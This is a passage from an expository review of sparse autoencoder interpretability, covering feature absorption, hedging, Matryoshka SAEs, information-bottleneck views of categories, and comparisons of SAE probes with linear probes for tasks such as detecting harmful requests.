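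Scores in all five domains were well above those for random labels, and further training on the labels generally raised them. But some of this convexity follows from how classifiers are built. A classifier's last step gives each class a score that is a linear function of the activation, then picks the highest. The activations for which one class scores higher than another lie on one side of a flat boundary. Each class's region is the overlap of such sides, which is always convex. The last layer must therefore pass the straight-line test perfectly, so high scores in earlier layers are more informative.

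Tětková and colleagues also found that networks tended to recognise a class better after further training if its region had been more convex beforehand. The correlations were 0.24 for convexity measured along straight lines and 0.22 along paths, although the researchers call the association strong. Convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to describe concepts in the vision model DINO as convex regions instead of directions, with extreme examples serving as prototypes.

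Convexity is even less useful for judging SAE latents. Most latents fire when a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation passes a threshold, and the activations on one side of a threshold always form a convex region. The latent that misses "short" therefore has a convex region, and so would a latent that fired on both city names and date formats. (Top-k SAEs differ, because whether one latent fires also depends on how strongly the others respond.) To rule out such latents, researchers have to test convexity in a space of properties that matter for the category, which brings back the problem of choosing the axes.

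### Three meanings of "sharp"

Calling a feature sharp can mean that it has a clear cut-off, with few borderline inputs. It can also mean that the feature is monosemantic, so that only one category triggers it, or that it is regular, with no arbitrary exceptions.

Every SAE latent has an exact cut-off by design, because its value is either zero or positive. A researcher could give any other direction a cut-off by choosing a threshold. So a clear cut-off is weak evidence that a category is good. A neuron that fires at full strength for cities, dates and code, and not at all for anything else, has a clear cut-off but isn't pure. A latent that fires on every S-word except "short" is pure but irregular.

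Precision and recall roughly measure the last two properties. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are correct, so impurity lowers it. Recall is the share of the category that the feature fires on, so arbitrary exceptions lower it. But recall doesn't distinguish random misses from systematic ones. A latent that misses one S-word in twenty at random is noisy, but it can have the same recall as one that consistently excludes particular words.

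### How "short" goes missing

Chanin and colleagues called such holes "feature absorption" and traced them to the sparsity penalty. Absorption occurs when one feature always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S".

They demonstrated it on artificial data with four features, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Then they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another. The general feature, which we can call "starts with S", was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and the specific one, "short", was present in 5 per cent, each at strength 1.

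A person would want a dictionary with one latent for each feature. In that dictionary, both latents fire on "short", for a sparsity penalty of 2, and only the S latent fires on other S-words, for a penalty of 1. Other S-words make up 20% of inputs and "short" makes up 5%, so the average penalty over all inputs is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30.

But another dictionary has a lower average penalty. Let the "short" latent's direction be the sum of the two features' directions, so that this latent can by itself reconstruct "short". As with the latent for blue squares, combining two directions lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. The S latent must now be 0 on "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice. Its encoder can subtract the strength of the "short" feature from that of the S feature, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The average penalty falls to about 0.27,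 and the reconstruction is still perfect.

The SAE learned this lower-loss version, while its latents for the two independent features stayed correct. The S latent's direction was still exactly right, but the latent didn't fire in every case where it should have. Someone who inspected only the dictionary's directions would have missed this error.

The same thing seems to have happened with the real word "short" in Gemma-2-2B. The latent for that word, latent 1085, has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 before ablating it.

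Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was worse in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents for a letter are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

### When 95 per cent isn't enough

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, illustrate absorption with a latent that fires on 95 per cent of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent. Suppose there are 1,000 S-words and the latent never fires on anything else, which the illustration leaves open. Then

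$$\text{precision} = \frac{950}{950} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{950}{1000} = 0.95, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.95}{1 + 0.95} \approx 0.97$$

This is an excellent score, well above the 0.81 of the main S latent in Gemma-2-2B. But the missed words matter more if they are common. If the 50 missed words include "she", "so" and "said", they could easily make up 40 per cent of the S-words in ordinary text. The latent would then detect only 60 per cent of the S-words in that text, even though it detects 95 per cent of the words on the list.

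Holes would be more dangerous in a latent used to detect deception. The latent would miss the same kind of deception every time, so checking more examples of that kind wouldn't help. Someone who looked only at the cases where it fired couldn't tell that it had missed any.

Adjusting the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the opposite. No SAE did as well as the probes.

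### Fewer latents, different faults

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. A dictionary with only one latent for the two features avoids it, because there is no other latent to absorb the S direction. But that single latent has a different flaw, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

They give an example in which a general feature occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with a specific one in 10 per cent. Ideally, the one available latent would represent the general feature and ignore the other. Suppose its direction is tilted by an angle θ from the general feature towards the specific one, and the SAE uses the same direction to encode and decode. Leaving out the bias terms, the average squared error is

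$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The reconstruction error falls from 0.10 with no tilt to a minimum of 0.07 at a tilt of about 17 degrees. The best latent for reconstruction is therefore a blend, with about 30 per cent as much of the specific feature as of the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the blended latent fires on no more inputs than a latent for the general feature alone.

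Absorption stops a latent from firing on some inputs where it should, while hedging mixes part of another feature into the latent's direction. A researcher who steered with the blended S latent would also push the model slightly towards "short". Hedging can happen when two features are only correlated, even if neither implies the other. Most features in a language model are probably correlated with others, and even very large dictionaries seem to miss some features, so hedging is probably common.

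To measure hedging in real SAEs, the hedging study added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a newly represented feature should then lose that part. The study therefore tested whether the old latents' directions shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. In one case, it added a single latent, which came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this feature responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages often use to link to stylesheets. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

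Widening an SAE's dictionary therefore reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the opposite.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get the benefits of both sizes with a single SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors at every size:

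$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2$$

where â_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. (The full loss also includes a standard term to keep latents from going unused.) Suppose the S latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the S latent had a hole at "short", the smallest group would reconstruct that word badly, because the latent that fills the hole wouldn't be available yet.

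On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design. It used one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. It explained slightly less of the variance than BatchTopK (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

Another example involves meaning rather than spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

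But the smallest group is effectively a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues note in the hedging study that absorption makes the general latent respond less when the specific feature is present, while hedging makes it respond more. They gave each group's error an adjustable weight so that the two faults could partly cancel. On artificial data, a weight of 0.25 for the inner group gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one did better on several tests than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. Heavier weights on the inner groups worked better on one test, for reasons they couldn't explain. They also showed that one set of weights can't always cancel both faults for every feature.

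Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and on several tests of how well an SAE separates concepts, despite slightly worse reconstruction. *HiPACE* (2026) summarizes those results and adds that the advantage is clearest at a moderate L0. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

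Other remedies target the causes of absorption more directly. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in two models after disrupting patterns of co-occurring words in the training text. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to training losses that treat each input separately, and adds a penalty to make the SAE's selection of latents more consistent across inputs. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of general and specific features explicitly. The survey by Barez and colleagues still lists absorption among the main failures of SAEs. The high-quality evidence for any remedy comes mostly from tests on the first letters of words, where researchers know the right answer for every word. A method that works for spelling might do less well for categories like sarcasm.

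### The days of the week

Some features have no obvious place for a boundary. Engels and colleagues describe features that no single direction can express. The best-known example is a circle on which language models arrange the days of the week, with Sunday next to Monday.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, and a latent's direction points at Wednesday. Its dot product with each day is the cosine of the angle between them:

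| Day | Dot product with the Wednesday direction |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.90 |

With a threshold of 0, the latent fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and a researcher might label it "midweek". With a threshold of 0.7, it fires only on Wednesday. The model arranges the days the same way in both cases, so the threshold sets the edge of "midweek". The best description of this feature is the whole circle, with each day's position on it. An SAE that divides the circle among several latents could easily give the impression that the model has several unrelated categories.

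Regularity still makes sense for a graded response. The latent's response should fall steadily as you move away from Wednesday in either direction. If it fired on Tuesday and Thursday but not on Wednesday, that would be a flaw wherever you put the threshold. Quasi-concavity rules out this kind of dip.

### What a weak activation means

A feature that lies along a single direction can still fire strongly or weakly. If the strength carries meaning, reducing it to yes or no loses information.

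*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Another model rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the feature's description cleanly identified. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well, and weak ones less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired most strongly on references to the bridge, and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

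This looks like typicality, but there are other possible explanations. The strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or other features that aren't quite at right angles might interfere. Or the feature's description might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only when the feature fires weakly. Templeton and colleagues raise all of these possibilities without choosing between them. Testing the feature on sentences that leave no doubt about what they describe could help separate confidence from typicality. If a bird feature fires more weakly on an unmistakable penguin than on an unmistakable robin, lack of confidence can't be the reason.

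There is some evidence that the weakest activations are mostly noise. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding them down to zero could make a feature more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. They chose these four features because they were easy to describe, so the pattern may be less tidy in other features. We can reasonably conclude that activation strength carries some information within a feature, but not that it measures how fully an example belongs to the category.

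Comparing activation strengths between features is even riskier. The "short" latent fires five times as strongly as the main S latent, but "short" isn't five times as good an example of an S-word. The higher strength makes up for how little of the "short" latent's direction points towards S.

### Which kind of sharpness to ask for

Having a clear cut-off is a poor general standard for judging categories. The standard makes sense for spelling, where the category has an exact boundary. But people use "fruit" successfully without a clear cut-off, the days of the week don't need one, and every SAE latent has one whether or not it represents anything sensible.

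Purity has better support, because if a feature responds to unrelated categories, you can't tell from it which of them is present. But purity should be a matter of degree. Hedging seems to affect every SAE to some extent, and slight contamination may do little harm if you only want to detect a concept. Purity also depends on what counts as one category. If "city or date" counted as a single category, a neuron that responds to both cities and dates would be pure.

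Regularity has the strongest support. Any latent can look regular if its description lists the exceptions, so a better standard is that a feature should have an exception only where the model's behaviour has one too. The exception for "short" fails this standard: it is arbitrary, because the model's spelling has no such exception. The standard applies to graded categories as well as exact ones.

It is also difficult to apply when nobody has a list of right answers. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature fires on everything it should than whether its firings are correct, because it is hard to collect an unbiased set of texts about a concept. This makes deception a much harder case than spelling, and cases that a feature missed without anyone noticing would also matter more for deception.

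## Is a category good if it compresses and predicts well?

By the standard of prediction, a category is good to the extent that it helps you guess things you haven't observed. If you learn that an animal is a bird, you can guess that it lays eggs without having seen a nest. Researchers can measure how much a category helps with prediction without a list of everything that belongs in it, though they need such a list to find the inputs on which a latent should fire but doesn't.

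### Guessing what you haven't seen

In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson published a "rational analysis" of human categorization. He worked out how an ideal reasoner would form categories if their only purpose were to predict unseen properties. Let *F* be what the reasoner has observed about an object, and *j* a property they want to predict. Then

$$P(j\mid F)=\sum_k P(k\mid F)\,P(j\mid k)$$

where *k* runs over the categories. The reasoner doesn't have to settle on one of them. Suppose a sailor sees a fin and gives a 90 per cent chance to a fish and 10 per cent to a marine mammal. About 3 per cent of fish species bear live young, and all marine mammals do, so the sailor's probability of live birth is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.13. If the animal turns out to be a dolphin, this prediction scores −3.0 bits on Davis's measure, compared with −5.1 for someone who was certain that it was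 a fish.

Anderson's reasoner must also decide when to start a new category. After *n* objects, and before looking at the next one, the probability that it belongs to a new category is

$$P(\text{new})=\frac{1-c}{(1-c)+cn}$$

where *c* is the probability that any two objects belong together. With *c* at 0.5, this is 10 per cent after nine objects. The reasoner combines it with the object's observed properties and picks the most probable category. Anderson's procedure never revisits these decisions, so the same objects in a different order can produce different categories.

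Mark Gluck and James Corter had proposed a simpler measure, category utility, in 1985. Suppose you guess an object's properties at random, choosing each value as often as it occurs. You will guess a value of probability *p* with probability *p*, and the guess will be right with probability *p*, which contributes *p*² to your expected score. Category utility is the number of extra correct guesses you can expect from knowing the category. A common version divides by the number of categories, *K*:

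$$CU=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}P(c)\Big[\sum_v P(v\mid c)^2-\sum_v P(v)^2\Big]$$

where *v* runs over every value of every property. Take four animals: a grey bird, a brown bird, a grey fish and a brown fish. You have to guess each one's colour, whether it has feathers or scales, and whether it flies or swims.

| Grouping | Expected correct guesses, out of 3 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1.5 | 0 |
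| By colour | 2 | 0.25 |
| Birds and fish | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Each animal separately | 3 | 0.375 |

Grouping the animals into birds and fish scores highest, but only because the formula divides by *K*, the number of categories. Without that division, putting every animal in its own category would always score at least as high as any other grouping. The formula also counts every property equally. If the list included two more properties that always went with colour, the grouping by colour would score highest. Category utility therefore doesn't settle the dispute about dolphins, since someone still has to choose the properties.

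### Putting a price on detail

Dividing by the number of categories is a rough way to charge for detail. Information theory has a more principled one. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, describes how to simplify data *X* into a cheaper version X̂ by minimizing

$$I(X;\hat X)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,\hat X)\big]$$

The first term, the rate, is the number of bits that the simplified version keeps about the original. The second, the distortion, is the average error under the chosen measure *d*. A larger λ gives errors more weight and so favours keeping more detail.

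The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced around 2000, replaces the measure of error with a relevance variable *Y*, the thing that the summary is supposed to predict. The best summary *Z* minimizes

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

For example, let *X* be one of four equally likely words: "sun", "snake", "moon" or "mouse". Dividing them into two pairs always keeps 1 bit about which word it was. If *Y* is the first letter, pairing "sun" with "snake" also gives 1 bit about *Y*, so the objective to minimise is 1 − β. Pairing "sun" with "moon" gives no information about the letter, so the objective is 1. If *Y* is whether the word names an animal, these two results swap. Keeping all four words separate gives 2 − β in both cases, which is never the lowest value, because the extra bit doesn't help to predict *Y*.

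In practical systems, too, a category's value as a predictor depends on the purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares two uses of the category "which language this text is in". One system removes that information from its representations because it is noise in a search that matches texts by meaning across languages. Another strengthens it, since it is essential for controlling which language a model writes in.

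### Eight items on a line

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used a mixture of the two theories to compare human categories with those of language models. They had no external relevance variable. Instead, they measured how close together a category's members were in a model's embedding space, where an embedding is the vector that the model assigns to a word. Their objective is

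$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where e_i is the embedding of item *i* and ē_c is the average embedding in its cluster. When each item belongs to exactly one cluster, the complexity term depends only on the sizes of the clusters:

$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |c|\log_2|c|$$

Consider eight items at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 13 on a line. Two clusters of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The centre of the left cluster is 1.5, and the squared distances from it are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The right cluster has the same average, so the complexity plus β times the average squared distance is 1 + 1.25β.

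| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Cost | Cheapest when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 0 | 26.25 | 26.25β | below 0.04 |
| 0–3 and 10–13 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 + 1.25β | 0.04 to 1 |
| 0, 1, 10, 11 and 2, 3, 12, 13 | 1 | 25.25 | 1 + 25.25β | never |
| Four neighbouring pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2 + 0.25β | 1 to 4 |
| Eight single items | 3 | 0 | 3 | above 4 |

So β determines how fine the best grouping is, and insisting that there are really two categories here, or four, amounts to choosing a value of β. Not every grouping is defensible, though, because the mixed clusters score worse than the natural ones at any positive β.

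The right value of β also depends on the units of distance. If we double every distance, every distortion quadruples, and pairs start to score better than the two large clusters at β = 0.25 instead of 1. Shani and colleagues set β to 1 in their main comparison, but that value has no fixed meaning unless the embeddings are on the same scale.

### Do models compress more than people?

The study covered more than 40 models and 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories from the classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. For each model, the researchers grouped the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, which looks for clusters with small squared distances to their centres. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

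Every model matched the human categories better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the fixed embeddings at a model's input and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 at its best layer, as high as models a hundred times larger. BERT is bidirectional, meaning it reads a text in both directions, whereas most modern language models read from left to right and predict the next token. Bidirectional models also did better in a comparison of models with matched training data. But in the study's detailed table for fixed embeddings, the highest score is no more than 0.29, and BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three sets of items. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45, so the finding that models agree with people is more reliable than the reported amount of agreement.

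Agreement within categories was weaker. Shani and colleagues checked whether items that people rate as more typical of a category have embeddings closer to that of the category's name. For example, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Most correlations were below 0.2, while Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated the categories tended to match typicality less well than the input embeddings did. However, a model with a low correlation could still store information about typicality along some direction other than the one towards the category's name.

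The study claims that models compress more than people do and lose meaning as a result. Clusters from model embeddings had a lower loss 𝓛 than human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues interpret this to mean that models optimize for statistical efficiency and people for flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models from the start. The distances in the distortion term come from model embeddings, and k-means chooses its clusters to make those same distances small. People didn't form their categories that way, so their categories will almost certainly cost more. Suppose that, of the eight items on the line, those at 0, 1, 10 and 11 are edible and the others are poisonous. People who care about food would use the mixed clusters, which cost 1 + 25.25β and so look very inefficient. With edibility as the relevance variable, the mixed clusters score better,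 because they give the full bit of information about what is safe to eat, while the clusters of nearby items give none.

The result therefore shows that human categories don't coincide with the tightest clusters in these embeddings. This is a much smaller claim than one about how people and models trade compression against meaning. The researchers also made these clusters with k-means, and a model may not use them as categories. Across 13 models, the cost had no statistically significant correlation (−0.20) with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

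*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Tishby, 2018) applies the information bottleneck to colour words, with a relevance variable that comes from people. In its model, a speaker has a colour in mind and a listener tries to reconstruct it from the word. A good set of colour words uses few bits and still lets the listener get close to the right colour, as measured on a map based on human perception. The naming systems of more than 100 languages are near the theoretical limit. Languages with few colour words and languages with many can both be efficient, because they correspond to different values of β.

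So human categories can look nearly optimal or inefficient depending on what they are supposed to preserve. Colour is an unusually easy case because there are good measurements of which colours look alike to people. There are no equally good measurements for furniture, which is presumably part of why researchers use model embeddings instead.

### Short descriptions

Compression is also a standard for explanations, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects it to understanding. An equation and some starting conditions can describe the positions of an ideal pendulum over time, whereas a purely random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. The principle of minimum description length turns this into a rule for choosing a hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that takes the fewest total bits to state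 both the hypothesis and the data given that hypothesis.

Suppose that 100 words in a list of 1,000 start with S, and you want to tell someone which ones. Specifying an arbitrary set of 100 words takes about 464 bits. If you have both agreed that the answer will be a first letter, naming one of 26 letters takes 4.7 bits. Now suppose a latent fires on only 95 of the S-words. Specifying the five exceptions, such as "short", takes another 26 bits, which makes the description more than six times as long. Judging categories by description length therefore penalizes arbitrary exceptions.

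Measuring description length also avoids a problem with judging an SAE by sparsity alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent active at a time, without giving any insight into the model. Its L0 of 1 looks ideal as a measure of sparsity. But with a billion latents, naming the active one takes about 30 bits, and a full description would also have to include a billion directions.

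Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think compression is enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand the document better. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. This is sensible, but the difficult part is saying what counts as understanding. Length also depends on vocabulary, as it did with "grue". A rule about first letters is short only because the speaker and listener both have words for letters.

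### Finding a concept with a few latents

Researchers who want to use a model's categories usually have a concept in mind already, such as harmful requests. For them, the natural test of an SAE is how well a few of its latents identify the concept. Sparse probing measures this. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept and calculates, for each latent *i*,

$$d_i=\left|\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-}\right|$$

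which is the difference between its average activation on the two groups. They keep the *k* latents with the largest differences and train a simple classifier on those alone. If one latent is enough, the SAE has found something close to the concept without anyone asking for it. One weakness of this selection is that *d* depends on how strongly a latent normally fires, so a strong latent can outrank a weaker one that separates the groups better.

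In the comparison of SAE designs by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs did best at sparse probing, as they did on absorption. Researchers still have to compare SAEs with simpler methods to learn whether any of them is worth using, because this ranking only compares SAEs with each other.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the core tests on a Llama model. They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents, with five standard methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

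With so many methods, an SAE probe could easily win on the test data by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on each dataset's validation data, and only then measures it on the test set. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

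Most methods do well with plenty of clean data, so the researchers also tried harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested classifiers on a different kind of text from the training data, for example in another language. If an SAE's latents were the model's own concepts, a probe built from a few of them should have done better than other probes when data were scarce or misleading. SAE probes did no better on average than the alternatives in the first three conditions, and they often did worse when the kind of text changed.

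In one of the failures, a latent predicted almost perfectly but was still the wrong category. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English text, where the score is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. On a French translation of the text, the score dropped to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It seems to be a good detector for the English phrase but not for living rooms in general, and testing only on English text would have hidden the difference.

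Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while dictionary size mattered little. The latents that describe an activation most compactly are therefore not the best ones for predicting a given concept from it. Better prediction required less compression here, although the two often go together in theory.

### How much depends on the baseline

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of them, up from 2.2 per cent when the SAE probes also used only the last token. But the comparison was uneven, because the SAE probes could now use every token and the baselines could still use only one. Adding a baseline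 that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the share to 8.7 per cent. In their LessWrong essay *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing in this way once they had tried hard to build a strong alternative.

A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues did report better results for SAE probes on safety-related datasets, using the whole dictionary and reducing each latent to on or off. However, its baselines used a single token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline can't explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in their data, models and ways of choosing latents. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that an SAE's advantage over a weak baseline is poor evidence that its categories are good.

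Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on one important task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained probes for this, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the new data. No single SAE latent could fit the training set, and although around 20 latents could, they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

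Some of the gap comes from information that the SAE loses. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new data. They were less sure what caused the rest of the gap. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents for it. Or it may be such a combination, and the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it didn't call SAEs useless.

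Both groups found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless examples from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences, which probably helped the ordinary probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often conflicted with a well-known dataset's labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and judged 25 per cent of the labels wrong. The latent beat logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but did about equally well overall, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The researchers also found these errors by examining logistic regression's mistakes. SAEs still have a practical advantage in such work, because many latents already have descriptions, which a researcher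 can look through without knowing what to search for.

### Results from 2026

Scoring SAEs against human labels may be unfair, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. The best SAE design detected these features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. The gap therefore reflects a real limitation of current SAEs and not just noise in the tests, though part of it arises because SAEs, unlike the probes, are trained without labels.

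Ordinary probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of familiar concepts. The training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Both linear probes and SAEs failed on the new pair when there were more concepts than dimensions. Different combinations can then produce the same activation, as when three features stored in a plane cancel out. The paper proposes a method that still uses a sparse dictionary but replaces the SAE's one-step encoder with a separate search, for each input, for a small set of directions that explains it. This may not be enough, because the dictionary itself can be wrong.

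*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports more favourable results for a model trained on neutrino detector data. An SAE had separate latents for two properties that nobody had labelled, clean signals and a lower-quality kind of detector activity, while PCA merged them into one direction. However, a linear probe was better at predicting a labelled property, the error in the particle's reconstructed direction of travel. The probe scored 0.925, and no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that property.

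An ordinary probe is usually the better tool when you know which concept you want and have labelled examples, but an SAE can suggest categories when you don't know what to look for. Most of the evidence so far fits this division. However, high sparse-probing scores are weak support for the categories an SAE suggests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8 per cent lower than fully trained ones when the probe could use five latents.

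### Predictable but unused

Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that a model uses a category. Suppose a model stores a word's length and frequency along two perpendicular directions, and later layers use only those two numbers. A linear probe can then recover "length plus three times frequency", or any other weighted sum of the two, without error. These sums aren't extra categories in the model, because nothing in it responds to the sums themselves.

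Correlations in the data produce the same illusion. One task that Kantamneni and colleagues used was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent scored 0.82, and it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written samples more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Tracking punctuation helps a language model predict the next word, so the latent's success at this task is no evidence that the model has a category for AI writing.

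Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence for different claims. To show that a feature is a good predictor, researchers should test it on new data, compare it with a relevant baseline and rule out accidental correlations like the full stops. They have to intervene on the feature to show that it is part of how the model works.

The probe for harmful intent shows why the two claims need separate tests. It scores almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so it probably isn't just detecting punctuation. But it would be equally accurate whether the model has a single category for harmful requests that the SAE failed to find, or the probe combines many smaller categories, such as violence and deceit, that the model never combines.

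## Does the model use the category?

To find out whether the model has a single category for harmful requests, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to the output. Even a better probe can't show this, because probes only read activations.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers: *u*, which is 1 when a request is harmful and −1 when it isn't, and *w*, which is always 0. If later layers read only *w*, a probe on *u* will detect harmful requests perfectly, but changing *u* won't affect what the model does. The model may still refuse harmful requests, using information stored elsewhere. More generally, if a later layer computes the dot product *r*·*a* of a fixed vector *r* and the activation *a*, moving the activation one unit along a direction φ changes the result by *r*·φ. This change can be zero even if a probe along φ detects the concept perfectly.

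The causal standard is therefore that changing a feature should change whatever depends on the concept, and nothing else. Freiesleben turns part of this standard into a challenge to researchers, asking for a network in which "individual units coactivate with human concepts and removing them destroys the functional role" of those concepts. The image classifiers in that review don't meet the challenge. Up to 37 units in one network responded to airplanes, for example. Removing units from such classifiers reduced performance on the related class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

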